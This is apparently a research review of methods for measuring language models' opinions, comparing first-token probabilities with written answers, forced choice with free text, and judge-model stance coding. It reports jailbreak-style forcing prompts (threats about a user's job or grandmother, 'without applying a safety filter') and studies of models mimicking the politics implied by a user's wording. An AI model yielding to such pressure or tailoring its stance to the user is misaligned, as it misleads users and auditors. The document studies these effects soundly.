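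The correlation shows that the methods largely agree on which dilemmas a model finds more or less acceptable to act on, but not that the ratings are unbiased. If a model's preference for inaction lowered every rating by 0.2 and made every written decision more cautious, the ratings and decisions would still be correlated. The omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found is of this kind, and balancing or removing the words would not eliminate it.

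## Choosing between first-token probabilities and the written answer

Huang took the models' decisions from their written answers. OpinionQA and many later surveys use first-token probabilities instead, without letting the model finish its reply. The two methods agree if the model starts its reply with the label of the option it goes on to choose, but chat models often start with something else.

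### How the two readings come apart

A chat model may open with "Sure!" and name its choice several words later, or it may decline to answer. First-token reading still takes the most probable label as the model's answer, even when all the labels have small probabilities. The first word can also match a label without being the model's choice. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token reading would record as "A".

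The usual way of processing first-token probabilities for yes-or-no questions, described in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), removes refusals from the results completely. If a reply is likely to begin "As an AI model I cannot", researchers discard the probability of "As" and compute the shares of "yes" and "no" from the remaining probabilities. A model that refuses nine times in ten can therefore get the same result as one that never refuses.

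### Rescaling when the labels hold 3 percent

In a hypothetical question, the labels A, B, C and D have first-token probabilities of 0.020, 0.007, 0.002 and 0.001, a total of 0.03. Rescaling divides each by 0.03. The remaining 0.97 consists of 0.57 for "I", which begins refusals, and 0.40 for "Sure". In replies that begin with "Sure", the model chooses A 20 percent of the time, B 70 percent and C 10 percent.

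| Option | First-token probability | Rescaled share | Share of all written replies | Share of replies that choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 67% | 10.0% | 23% |
| B | 0.007 | 23% | 28.7% | 67% |
| C | 0.002 | 7% | 4.2% | 10% |
| D | 0.001 | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Refusal | – | – | 57.0% | – |

A has a two-thirds majority when answers are read from first-token probabilities. Most of the written replies make no choice, but B has a two-thirds majority among those that do.

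In general, let $p_i$ be the probability of label $i$ and $m$ the total for all labels. If a reply that opens with a label always chooses that option, the share of written replies choosing option $i$ is

$$s_i = p_i + \sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{labels}} p_t\,P(i \mid t),$$

where $t$ runs over the other possible first tokens. Rescaling ignores the sum, which is harmless only if replies with other openings divide among the options in the same way. Without that assumption, $s_i$ can lie anywhere between $p_i$ and $p_i + 1 - m$. For option A in the example, that means between 2 and 99 percent. If the labels held 95 percent and A had 0.60, the range would be 60 to 65 percent.

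Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed models a reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, and permitted only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as answers. Qwen3-4B began by answering the quoted question instead of giving a number. In one case the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion, but rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 still produced a complete forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62.

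The ranking of the labels can still be informative when their total probability is tiny. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" together typically had less than one ten-millionth of the probability, yet comparing the two after rescaling gave an AUC of 0.66 on one set of questions and 0.86 on another. Cappelletti and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. The model's most likely first token was a valid label for only 9.5 percent of the questions, but the label it ranked highest was correct for 63.1 percent.

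Those tests had correct answers, so the researchers could use them to check whether the ranking was meaningful. With an opinion question, they would have to let the model write its answer and compare that with the ranking. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the total probability on the options, looking at the most likely token overall, and reading what the model goes on to write. They also advise checking that the options start with different tokens. If every option starts with the same space token, for instance, first-token probabilities can't be used to tell them apart.

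### Scoring the full text of each option

Instead of reading a letter, one can compute how likely the model is to write "A great deal" or "Not at all" in full. For an option $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, following a prompt $x$, the probability is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Scoring each option by the probability of its full text avoids label bias if the prompt prints no letters. This method is still in use, for example in *JET* (2026). It tends to favor shorter options, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. Two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each give 0.09, while four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about 0.06. Researchers often average the log probabilities over the tokens instead, which puts the four-token option ahead.

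A harder problem is that several wordings of the same answer share its probability. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but a model is more likely to write "Bathtub". Because "Bathtub" isn't listed, its probability is ignored, and "Puddle" may score highest. The same can happen on an opinion survey. Suppose a model would write "a lot" with probability 0.30, "a great deal" with 0.10 and "not at all" with 0.20. The first two express the stronger view, and together they are twice as likely as "not at all". But if the survey lists only "A great deal" and "Not at all", then "Not at all" scores twice as high.

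Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a short generic text such as "the answer is:". This favors options that the question itself makes more likely. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 57.6 to 53.5 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. On attitude questions, it can also remove a real tendency to agree, as RBCorr can.

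Printing the options in the prompt reduces the competition because it shows the model which wording to use. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that leftover probability can't change the top answer if it is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. With 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", the remaining 0.10 can't close the gap of 0.20, even if all of it belongs to synonyms of "puddle". In the 3 percent example, the leftover is 0.97 and the gap is 0.013, so the top answer could change.

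A model can assign a high total probability to the answer options without using the question. In zero-shot tests on MMLU, showing models the options without the question raised the average total from 0 to 67 percent. Adding the question raised the total by about 3 percentage points and accuracy by about 12. The total therefore mostly measures whether the model has recognised the format.

### Comparing the readings on opinion questions

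Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token answer and the written answer disagree. They gave the 414 OpinionQA questions that ask for views on public issues to six chat models, three sizes of Llama 2 and three Mistral models. They asked every question ten times with the options reshuffled, and also varied the instruction. In the weakest version they told the model to select one of the options, in the next to give only a single letter, and in the strictest to start its answer with a single letter. A fourth version added a sample question with the line "Answer: C".

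The label with the highest first-token probability, including the label for "Refused", differed from the choice in the written reply in 66.2 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 percent for the 70B model. The Mistral models generally had lower mismatch rates. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

Refusals were a major cause of the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers, but a considerable part of it was unrelated to them. Llama 2 7B refused in up to 51.4 percent of cases, including replies that chose "Refused" and those that declined in other words, while the 70B model refused in fewer than 10 percent. Santurkar and colleagues had reported few refusals.

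The sample question caused a different error. With "Answer: C" in the prompt, first-token reading gave "C" for Llama 2 70B about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent under the strictest instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly. The options were shuffled, so a preference for their content can't explain the 85 percent. The first-token probabilities largely reflected the "C" in the example. Replacing "C" with "A/B/C" shifted both the first-token and the written answers toward "A" and "B".

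To classify the written answers, one person labelled 2,070 replies, 414 from each of five models, and a second person reviewed the labels. The sixth model's replies were regular enough to classify with simple rules. The researchers fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model on about four fifths of the labelled replies and tested it on the rest, where it matched the human labels 99 percent of the time. Searching for a letter followed by a full stop matched them 55 percent of the time, and the same model without fine-tuning or examples matched them 35 percent of the time.

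That is strong evidence for the classifier on these models, but all the labelled replies were responses to the single-letter instruction. Some replies are also hard to classify. One settled on "C or D", and the test counted either letter as correct. When asked whether hunting was a reason for owning a gun, a model wrote that the "correct answer" was "Major reason" because the question listed hunting as a valid reason. The classifier should record that choice, but the model was treating a survey question as a comprehension exercise. A written answer shows what the model tells a user, but that may not be an opinion.

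### Which reading is steadier

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested how much the first-token answer and the written answer each change when the prompt changes. The researchers asked four chat models to answer factual MMLU questions with a single letter. They reshuffled the options and computed the entropy of the answers in bits, where 0 means the same answer every time.

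| Model | Readings disagree | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were steadier than first tokens for the three models in which the two often disagreed. For Mistral 7B, the two were equally steady when the options were reordered, and first tokens were slightly steadier when the question contained typing errors (0.32 against 0.34). In the earlier opinion study, the larger Mixtral model's first tokens were clearly steadier than its written answers, with entropies of 0.52 and 0.68 under the weakest instruction. First tokens can therefore be as steady as written answers, or steadier, when a model reliably opens with its chosen letter.

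First-token probabilities and written answers disagreed partly because the answer letter was not always the first token. Llama 2 started its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before giving a letter. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the results slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers. Even after correction with PriDe, the first-token probabilities of Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B had more selection bias than their written answers. For Mistral 7B, by contrast, the bias was already small, and PriDe reduced it further.

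Refusals make a model's written answers look steadier than its choices are. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios section, and its written answers there had an RStd of zero, the score of a perfectly unbiased model. The same problem affects the opinion study, because a model that refuses in every option order counts as perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B's entropy in that study was 1.19 for first tokens and 0.41 for written answers. Comparing the steadiness of its opinions would require reporting refusals separately and computing the entropy from the remaining answers.

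Both studies tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so their percentages are out of date, but a larger comparison with newer models supports the same conclusion. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of obtaining survey answers in 32 million simulated responses from open models of the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The researchers presented the options as words or letters, in the original or reversed order, and measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

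For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token reading and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. Restricting the first token to valid options raised the first-token figure to 0.53. Beginning the reply with "My answer is" gave only 0.32, so a reply that opens in the right format can still depend heavily on the layout. For the smallest models, first-token reading scored higher than free text, at 0.34 compared with 0.20. The models were predicting how people described to them would answer, so these figures don't directly measure how steady a model's own views are.

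### Reasoning models and hidden probabilities

Many current chat models reason in writing before they answer, and the first token of that reasoning gives little information about the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) had models begin their solutions to reasoning problems with each of their 20 most likely first tokens. Gemma4-31B-it put nearly all its probability on one token, but its solutions were correct about as often when they began with the others. A base model spread its probability more evenly, and its accuracy fell from 70.0 percent with the most likely token to 55.3 percent with the twentieth.

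Ahnert and colleagues therefore read the probabilities of reasoning models at the first token after the reasoning. But by then the reasoning has usually settled the matter. If $r$ is a chain of reasoning, the probability that the model chooses option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(i \mid r).$$

Reading the answer token's probabilities after a single chain of reasoning gives only $P(i \mid r)$, the probability of option $i$ given that chain $r$. Suppose seven chains in ten end in support for stricter gun laws and three in opposition. After any one chain, the model may put almost all the probability on one answer, so a single reading would put support near 100 or 0 percent instead of 70. The researcher has to generate many chains and average the probabilities, and counting the written answers is then just as easy.

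Written answers from reasoning models need their own extraction rules. For exam questions, Ok and colleagues take the last explicit answer in the text. If there is none, they take the last letter standing alone, and if there is no such letter either, they treat the question as unusable. On an opinion survey, that last rule would discard refusals, which first-token reading also loses.

For many commercial models, only the written answer is available. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini did not provide token probabilities at the time. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), da Silva, Lukk and colleagues used both methods on their open models but could use only written answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, because the service gave no usable probabilities while the model was reasoning.

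Researchers can estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. With 100 replies and an even split, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Sampled answers are also harder to reproduce. When da Silva and colleagues reran an older study's prompts on Mixtral, the token probabilities matched the archived results, but the sampled answers did not fully. Their software also differed from the original, so sampling may not be the only reason for the mismatch.

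### False differences between base and chat models

First-token reading suits a base model because a letter is the natural continuation of a questionnaire that ends in "Answer:". *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate human behaviour, found that the answer tokens held as much as 0.98 of the probability even in a base model with half a billion parameters. If that model writes its answer, the software draws a letter from those same probabilities, so the two readings differ only by sampling noise. Longer free text from a base model is harder to use because, as Wang and colleagues note in *Look at the Text*, such models follow instructions poorly, which can leave nothing interpretable to classify.

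Applying first-token reading to both models can give a misleading comparison, even though the method is the same. Suppose a base model puts 95 percent of its probability on the labels and two thirds of that on B, and its chat version is the model in the 3 percent example. First-token reading would suggest that post-training moved the majority from B to A, but when the chat model makes a choice in its written answers, it still favours B by the same margin. Post-training made it refuse 57 percent of the time, and rescaling removes those refusals from the result.

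Measuring each model in a different way can also create an apparent difference between them. Suppose both models would choose "stricter" with a probability of 0.55. A researcher who reads the base model's probabilities reports 55 percent. If the same researcher has the chat model write its answer at temperature zero, which always selects the most likely token, the answer will be "stricter" every time. Post-training would then appear to have raised the share from 55 to 100 percent. Sampling many replies at the chat model's unaltered probabilities avoids this error.

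*SimBench* takes base models' answers from token probabilities and asks chat models to state a percentage for each option. Each method is reasonable for its kind of model, but any difference between the two groups then includes the effect of using different methods. The best prompt may also depend on the kind of model. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend leaving the options out of the prompt for base models and correcting the probabilities afterwards, but showing lettered options to instruction-tuned models without correcting the probabilities. Their models were not matched base and chat pairs, so we can't tell how much of the difference in recommendations is due to tuning itself.

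A safer comparison uses both first-token probabilities and written answers for each model, with the same questions and option orders. For the base model, researchers sample letters as well as record their probabilities. For the chat model, they record the total probability on the labels and classify the full replies, with refusals as a separate category. Starting the chat model's reply with "My answer is" can bring the labels' total closer to the base model's, but it also makes refusing harder, so researchers have to measure the refusal rate on replies without that opening. If the base and chat models differ under one method and agree under the other, researchers can't yet treat the difference as a change of opinion.

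## Forcing a choice or letting the model write freely

Classifying a model's full reply helps only if the reply contains a choice. When a researcher gives a chat model a political statement, the model may reply that an AI has no opinions and then set out the arguments on both sides. Researchers often respond with a forced choice, a prompt that tells the model to pick one of the listed options and does not allow neutrality or refusal. Others omit the options, let the model write freely, and code the stance of the text.

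The answer format is separate from whether the model must take a stance. A researcher can list options without requiring the model to pick one, or can require a clear stance in free text, as Huang did for the written decisions on moral dilemmas. An experiment that changes both at once can't separate their effects.

### The Political Compass Test without force

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) varied in steps the answer format and how strongly they pushed models to choose an option. They used the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to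 authoritarian, each from −10 to 10.

Twelve earlier papers used this test on language models, and ten of them forced the model to choose an option. One described forcing a choice as giving the model the freedom to show its biases. In another, the researcher repeated each prompt up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer, and picked an option at random if it never did. These random picks pull the score toward the centre for a model that often fails to give a valid answer.

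Röttger and colleagues first showed ten chat models each proposition with its four options and asked for an opinion without forcing a choice. They counted an answer as valid if it picked exactly one option. They then added increasingly forceful instructions to choose one.

| Model | Valid answers without force | Valid answers with force |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% with every forcing prompt |
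| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Most with the mildest prompt |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Many with plain instructions, few with threats |
| Llama 2 70B | Between 6.5% and 45.2% | Many with plain instructions, few with threats |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Many with plain instructions, few with threats |
| GPT-3.5, later version | 1 answer in 62 | At least 80.6% |
| GPT-3.5, earlier version | None | At least 80.6%, more with stronger prompts |
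| Zephyr 7B | None | Most with the mildest prompt |
| GPT-4, both versions | None | Few or none |

Even the most compliant model did not choose an option for about a quarter of the propositions. GPT-3.5, which all twelve earlier papers had tested, almost never chose one unless the prompt forced it to.

Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals. In 63 the model argued both sides of the proposition, and in 22 it argued only one, so the disclaimer is a poor sign of neutrality. It is also a stretch to call the 63 balanced answers invalid, since they fail only because the questionnaire has no option for them.

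### Stronger pressure and small rewordings

The mildest forcing prompt told the model to answer only with the label. The next added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would lose their job if the model didn't comply, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would die as well. The researchers borrowed these threats from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

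A single forcing prompt thus produces a full set of answers from one model and almost none from another. Comparisons of forced scores can therefore include only the models that answered, and GPT-4 could not have been among them. Some researchers avoid this problem by not relying on the prompt to get an answer. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, restricts the model's output to the valid options, so a refusal is impossible whatever the prompt. First-token reading with rescaling also rules out refusals.

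Even when a model complies, small changes in the question can change its score. The researchers tested the two models that gave the most valid answers, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the later GPT-3.5, with the prompt about losing a job. They reworded only the opening question in ten ways, such as "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion".

Mistral moved from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis and from −5.2 to −3.5 on the social axis between its two most distant results. GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis. Both distances are about 3 points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's 2020 chart. Across the ten wordings of the prompt, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked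 for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the compass under all ten wordings. Any one wording would have been enough to identify the quadrant, but it could easily have misled someone who wanted to compare two models or to know where a model stands on a particular proposition.

### From listed options to free text

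In the last experiment, the researchers kept the propositions and removed the options. They gave the same two models ten prompts, each describing a situation where a person might give an opinion, such as a debate, a podcast, a newspaper commentary or a personal blog.

GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in most multiple-choice versions but disagreed with them in most free-text versions. Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Ordinary instability would have produced some changes in each direction, so the shift is systematic.

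The free-text prompts also told the model to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing. Both conditions therefore forced a choice, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of format. It doesn't show what the models would have written if the prompt had let them stay neutral. Even when told to take a stance, GPT-3.5 took neither side in 8.7 percent of its free-text answers, compared with 1.9 percent of its multiple-choice answers. The conditions also differed in role, because a model writing "its" blog post is playing a person with opinions, which the multiple-choice prompt did not ask it to do.

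The models' answers were somewhat more consistent across prompts in free text than in the multiple-choice format. Mistral contradicted itself on only 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13, fewer than with multiple choice. The researchers point out that this may only reflect the models' tendency to disagree in free text, since a model that disagreed with everything would be perfectly consistent.

### Ideology or fewer agreements

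Röttger and colleagues also report that where answers changed in free text, both models generally became more right-leaning and more libertarian. But every change was from agreement to disagreement, so its political direction depends entirely on how the test words the proposition. For example, disagreeing with "the rich are too highly taxed" moves a model left, while disagreeing with "land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold" moves it right.

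The test's wording is lopsided on the social axis. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the test's secret scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Of the 18 propositions that affect the economic score, agreement counts as left-wing on half and right-wing on the other half. Of the 43 that affect the social score, 31 point one way and 12 the other. Agreement must count as authoritarian in the larger group, because most of the propositions state an authoritarian view, such as "an eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth". Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the items by hand and found a similar imbalance on the social axis, with 25 right-coded and 10 left-coded.

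The counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages. As a check, the last column shows what to expect if the changes had been spread evenly across all the propositions on each axis, regardless of their politics.

| Axis and model | Changed answers | Reported direction | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, GPT-3.5 | 6 | 4 toward the right (67%) | 50% |
| Economic, Mistral 7B | 10 | 7 toward the right (70%) | 50% |
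| Social, GPT-3.5 | 13 | 11 toward libertarian (85%) | 72% |
| Social, Mistral 7B | 13 | 9 toward libertarian (69%) | 72% |

Mistral's social changes are almost exactly what the wording alone would produce. GPT-3.5's are more one-sided, but a true rate of 72 percent would still give 11 or more out of 13 about one time in four.

The economic baseline of 50 percent is too low, because a model can only stop agreeing with something it agreed with before. If it agreed with $a$ left-worded and $b$ right-worded propositions, and each agreement was equally likely to turn into a disagreement, the expected share of changes toward the right is

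$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Both models scored left of centre in the multiple-choice format, so they presumably agreed with more left-worded propositions than right-worded ones. A loss of agreement unrelated to politics would then look like a move to the right. If a model had agreed with six left-worded propositions and three right-worded ones, for instance, 67 percent of the agreements it lost would be expected to be with left-worded propositions.

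The same correction works in the other direction on the social axis. Both models scored as libertarian, so they probably agreed with a smaller share of the authoritarian propositions than of the libertarian ones, and the baseline for this axis should be below 72 percent. GPT-3.5 could therefore really have shifted in a libertarian direction, but thirteen changes are too few to establish that it did.

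The extreme case fits this reading. According to Debevc and colleagues, a respondent who strongly disagrees with everything gets an economic score of 0 and a social score 4.36 points from the centre. They place the social score on the authoritarian side, but this must be a sign error, because the statements are mostly authoritarian and rejecting them makes a respondent more libertarian. With the sign corrected, the respondent is to the right of GPT-3.5's two most distant multiple-choice results and about as libertarian as the more extreme of the two. The models also mostly disagreed in free text, where people labelled 158 of 200 sampled answers as disagreeing and 32 as agreeing.

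The models may have agreed so much when they had options to choose from because they tend to agree with whatever the prompt states. Option order may also have contributed, because the test lists its two agreeing options last, and Rupprecht and colleagues found that chat models favour the end of a survey scale. Röttger and colleagues did not vary the order, so their data can't be used to separate these explanations. They do mention an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 looked considerably more centrist on a negated version of the test, as one would expect if part of its score came from a tendency to agree regardless of content.

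Törnberg and Schimmel draw a different conclusion from the imbalance. A model that tends to agree collects more right-coded than left-coded points on this test, so if models still score far to the left, the test understates their left lean. That argument holds for multiple-choice results, where models tend to agree, but not for free text, where these two models tended to disagree.

### Arguments about forcing

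Researchers use forced choice mainly to get a score for every model on every question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass format as a consistent basis for comparing millions of responses, and says an open-ended version would be computationally impractical at that scale. But it acknowledges that fixed options miss much of what an open answer would contain.

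Letting models write freely takes a lot of computing, but a well-equipped team can now manage it. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, sampled about 3.2 million texts from each of eight models, though they had 128 Intel processors for part of the work. Forced-choice scores are also less comparable than they look. They cover every question, but if one model chose an option when simply asked and another only after a threat, their scores describe behaviour under different amounts of pressure.

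A better argument for forcing a choice is that evasion can conceal a lean. A developer can train a model to open with a disclaimer without changing the arguments that follow, and 22 of the 100 invalid answers did argue one side. If the forced choice shows the same lean, researchers don't have to read the text to find it. But they can find the lean in those 22 answers without forcing a choice, because it is already in the text. Forcing a choice adds something only for the 63 balanced answers, where it produces a side that the model had not taken.

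The central objection to forcing a choice, made by Röttger and colleagues, is that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks when forced doesn't justify conclusions about the model. One reply is that users sometimes force choices too. Someone may ask for a one-word answer, and a company may have a model sort comments into "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A forced answer is good evidence about those situations, and using it this way is consistent with the researchers' recommendation to limit claims to the setting tested. But it can't support the idea, found in some earlier papers, that forcing uncovers the model's real opinion beneath its evasions.

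Instructions that force a choice can also push the answer in a particular direction. One prompt Debevc and colleagues used told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this prompt was associated with a social score 0.59 to 3.12 points more authoritarian in all 12 model variants they tested. It also raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 3 (strong agreement), though the item-level figures are exploratory. A researcher who used such an instruction only to prevent refusals would have reported a more authoritarian model.

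Adding options is a possible compromise. *Whose Side Are You On?* lets the model answer "neutral" or "not sure" as well as "support" or "oppose", which removes the worst of the pressure to take a side. Röttger and colleagues doubt that a longer list would be enough, because the invalid answers they read were too varied for any set of options. They are right if the aim is to record everything in an answer, but "neutral" and "refused" would have covered most of those answers in a count of how often a model takes sides.

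Researchers can also ask a model for a piece of writing instead of an opinion. *POW* (2025) used indirect writing tasks on 27 models and recommends them because models refuse less often, which it takes as giving a more accurate picture of their stances. But fewer refusals don't imply greater accuracy, since forced multiple choice also reduces refusals, and an essay prompt can create a stance just as an instruction to choose can.

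Didenko and colleagues review earlier comparisons and conclude that forced choice changes models' answers systematically, but that researchers disagree about the direction. One study found stronger cultural leanings when it removed the closed options, while another found fairly consistent results across formats. In a spot check of six free-text answers by GPT-4, five were balanced between the cultural poles, but a forced-choice question would have recorded all five as preferences.

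### Coding a stance from free text

When a model writes freely, researchers have to decide which opinion its text expresses. They usually define a few stance categories, have at least two people label a sample independently, and settle the disagreements. They then test a second language model, the judge, against those labels before using it on the remaining texts.

The choice of categories determines what the results can show. For the free-text Political Compass answers, Röttger and colleagues used "agree", "disagree" and "neither". The last of these combined refusals, balanced discussions and everything else. It was adequate there because the prompts demanded a stance and few answers fell into it. In a study without force, it would combine a model that declines to discuss abortion with one that explains both positions at length. *IssueBench* uses a five-point scale and a separate category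 for refusals:

1. only favourable to the issue
2. mostly favourable, with a brief mention of the other side
3. neutral or ambivalent
4. mostly unfavourable
5. only unfavourable

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how clear the texts are, and forcing a choice makes answers easier to label by removing the unclear ones. In the sample of 200 forced free-text answers, two people disagreed on only 5, and GPT-4 matched the final labels for 99 percent of Mistral's answers and 100 percent of GPT-3.5's. But these texts were easy to label, and marking every one "disagree" would have been right 79 percent of the time. When the same team labelled 100 unforced answers as arguing both sides, arguing one side, refusing or none of these, two readers disagreed on 18, and in 10 of those cases only one of them saw a refusal.

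For *IssueBench*, two people labelled 500 texts and disagreed on 14. The researchers tried 13 judge models and chose Llama 3.1 70B, which reached a macro F1 of 0.77. Macro F1 is the average, over the categories, of a score that combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Most of the errors were between "only" and "mostly", and merging those raised the score to 0.88. The judge almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one, so its labels are more reliable for the direction of an opinion than for its strength.

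Small validation samples leave much more doubt. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, models reply to politicians' posts or quote them with a comment, and Gemma 3 27B codes the stance. People judged its label correct for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 quotes. With only 35 cases, the 80 percent accuracy observed for quotes is compatible with a true accuracy of about 64 to 90 percent.

The judge's errors distort results most when they favour one side. Suppose a model writes neutral texts 60 percent of the time and favourable and unfavourable ones 20 percent each. If the judge codes one neutral text in five as favourable and makes no other mistakes, the model appears to favour the issue by 32 percent to 20, a 12-point lean that comes entirely from the judge. The judge's overall accuracy, 88 percent, would not show this bias, so researchers need to publish which categories the judge confuses.

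A panel of judges helps with some statistics but not all. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) had three models score each text from 1 to 5 and took the median. When they repeated the analysis with each judge alone, the average effects changed by a mean of only 0.09 points. The share of cases in which rewording a question moved a model to the other side of an issue varied much more. It was 9.8 percent with the median, 7.8 percent with one judge and 20.5 percent with another. Many texts score close to the neutral midpoint, where a slightly stricter or more lenient judge can move a text to the other side without changing the average much.

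The researchers checked the judges against human ratings only on texts from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three people rated 200 of these texts, and their median was within one point of the judges' median in 95 percent of cases and on the same side in 80.5 percent. On texts from the three closed models, which the human check left out, pairs of judges chose the same side, or both chose neutral, in only 40 to 58 percent of cases, compared with 70 to 78 percent for the open-weight models.

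The judge may also be one of the models under test. All three judges in this study were, although they weren't told which model had written each text, and so was Llama 3.1 70B in *IssueBench*. Debevc and colleagues had each model classify its own answer. Where both the text and the classification were clear, they matched 95 percent of the time, but only 75.3 percent of the time for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B. A small model's opinions can therefore look unstable partly because its answers were misclassified.

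### Writing first, then choosing

Debevc and colleagues tested the effect of format more carefully than earlier work on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, using eight newer chat models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They gave the models the Political Compass Test and, in their main experiment, read the probabilities of the answer labels directly across 300 combinations of language, wording, label type and option order, covering 14 languages. They also balanced the positions and labels of the options.

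Under this protocol, the larger models leaned left and libertarian. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, but this was not a sign of moderate views, since 50 percent of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, the same share that guessing would produce. For Gemma 3 27B, the figure was about 70 percent. Changing the language typically moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, too little to change the overall pattern.

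They then compared direct reading with two other protocols, in English only. In the first, the model wrote an answer in its own words and then classified it under one of the four options. In the second, which only the Qwen models support, it also reasoned before writing. On average, writing first lowered the economic score by 0.65 (further left) and the social score by 0.72 (further toward libertarian). With reasoning, the scores were 1.91 and 1.54 lower than with direct reading.

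The substantive conclusion therefore stayed the same, and the lean, if anything, grew. The size of the increase is uncertain because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the direct and written protocols, and the confidence intervals for writing without reasoning include zero. A much larger comparison of Qwen with and without reasoning, which also included role-playing conditions, found an economic shift of only −0.33. Reasoning may not have caused even this shift, because the two modes also differed in temperature and length limits.

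The economic shift is opposite to the one in the 2024 experiment, where free text moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral to the right. This is further evidence that the earlier shift was not a general effect of letting models write. Balancing the order of the options may have removed some of the agreement that inflated the older multiple-choice scores. However, the written protocol still requires the model to end by choosing one of four options, none of them neutral, so even a balanced answer becomes agreement or disagreement.

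### The same issue in two formats

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not require models to take a side. They asked seven open-weight and three closed models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, about ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one format, the model rated its agreement with a statement on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. In the other, it wrote at most 50 words in reply to a question that didn't ask for its personal opinion.

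The study examines whether a model's stance shifts toward the politics implied by the user's wording, which the authors call ideological mimicry. One version of a question might refer to military assistance for "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other to assistance for "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation". All ten models shifted toward the politics implied by the wording in both formats, so the main conclusion does not depend on the format.

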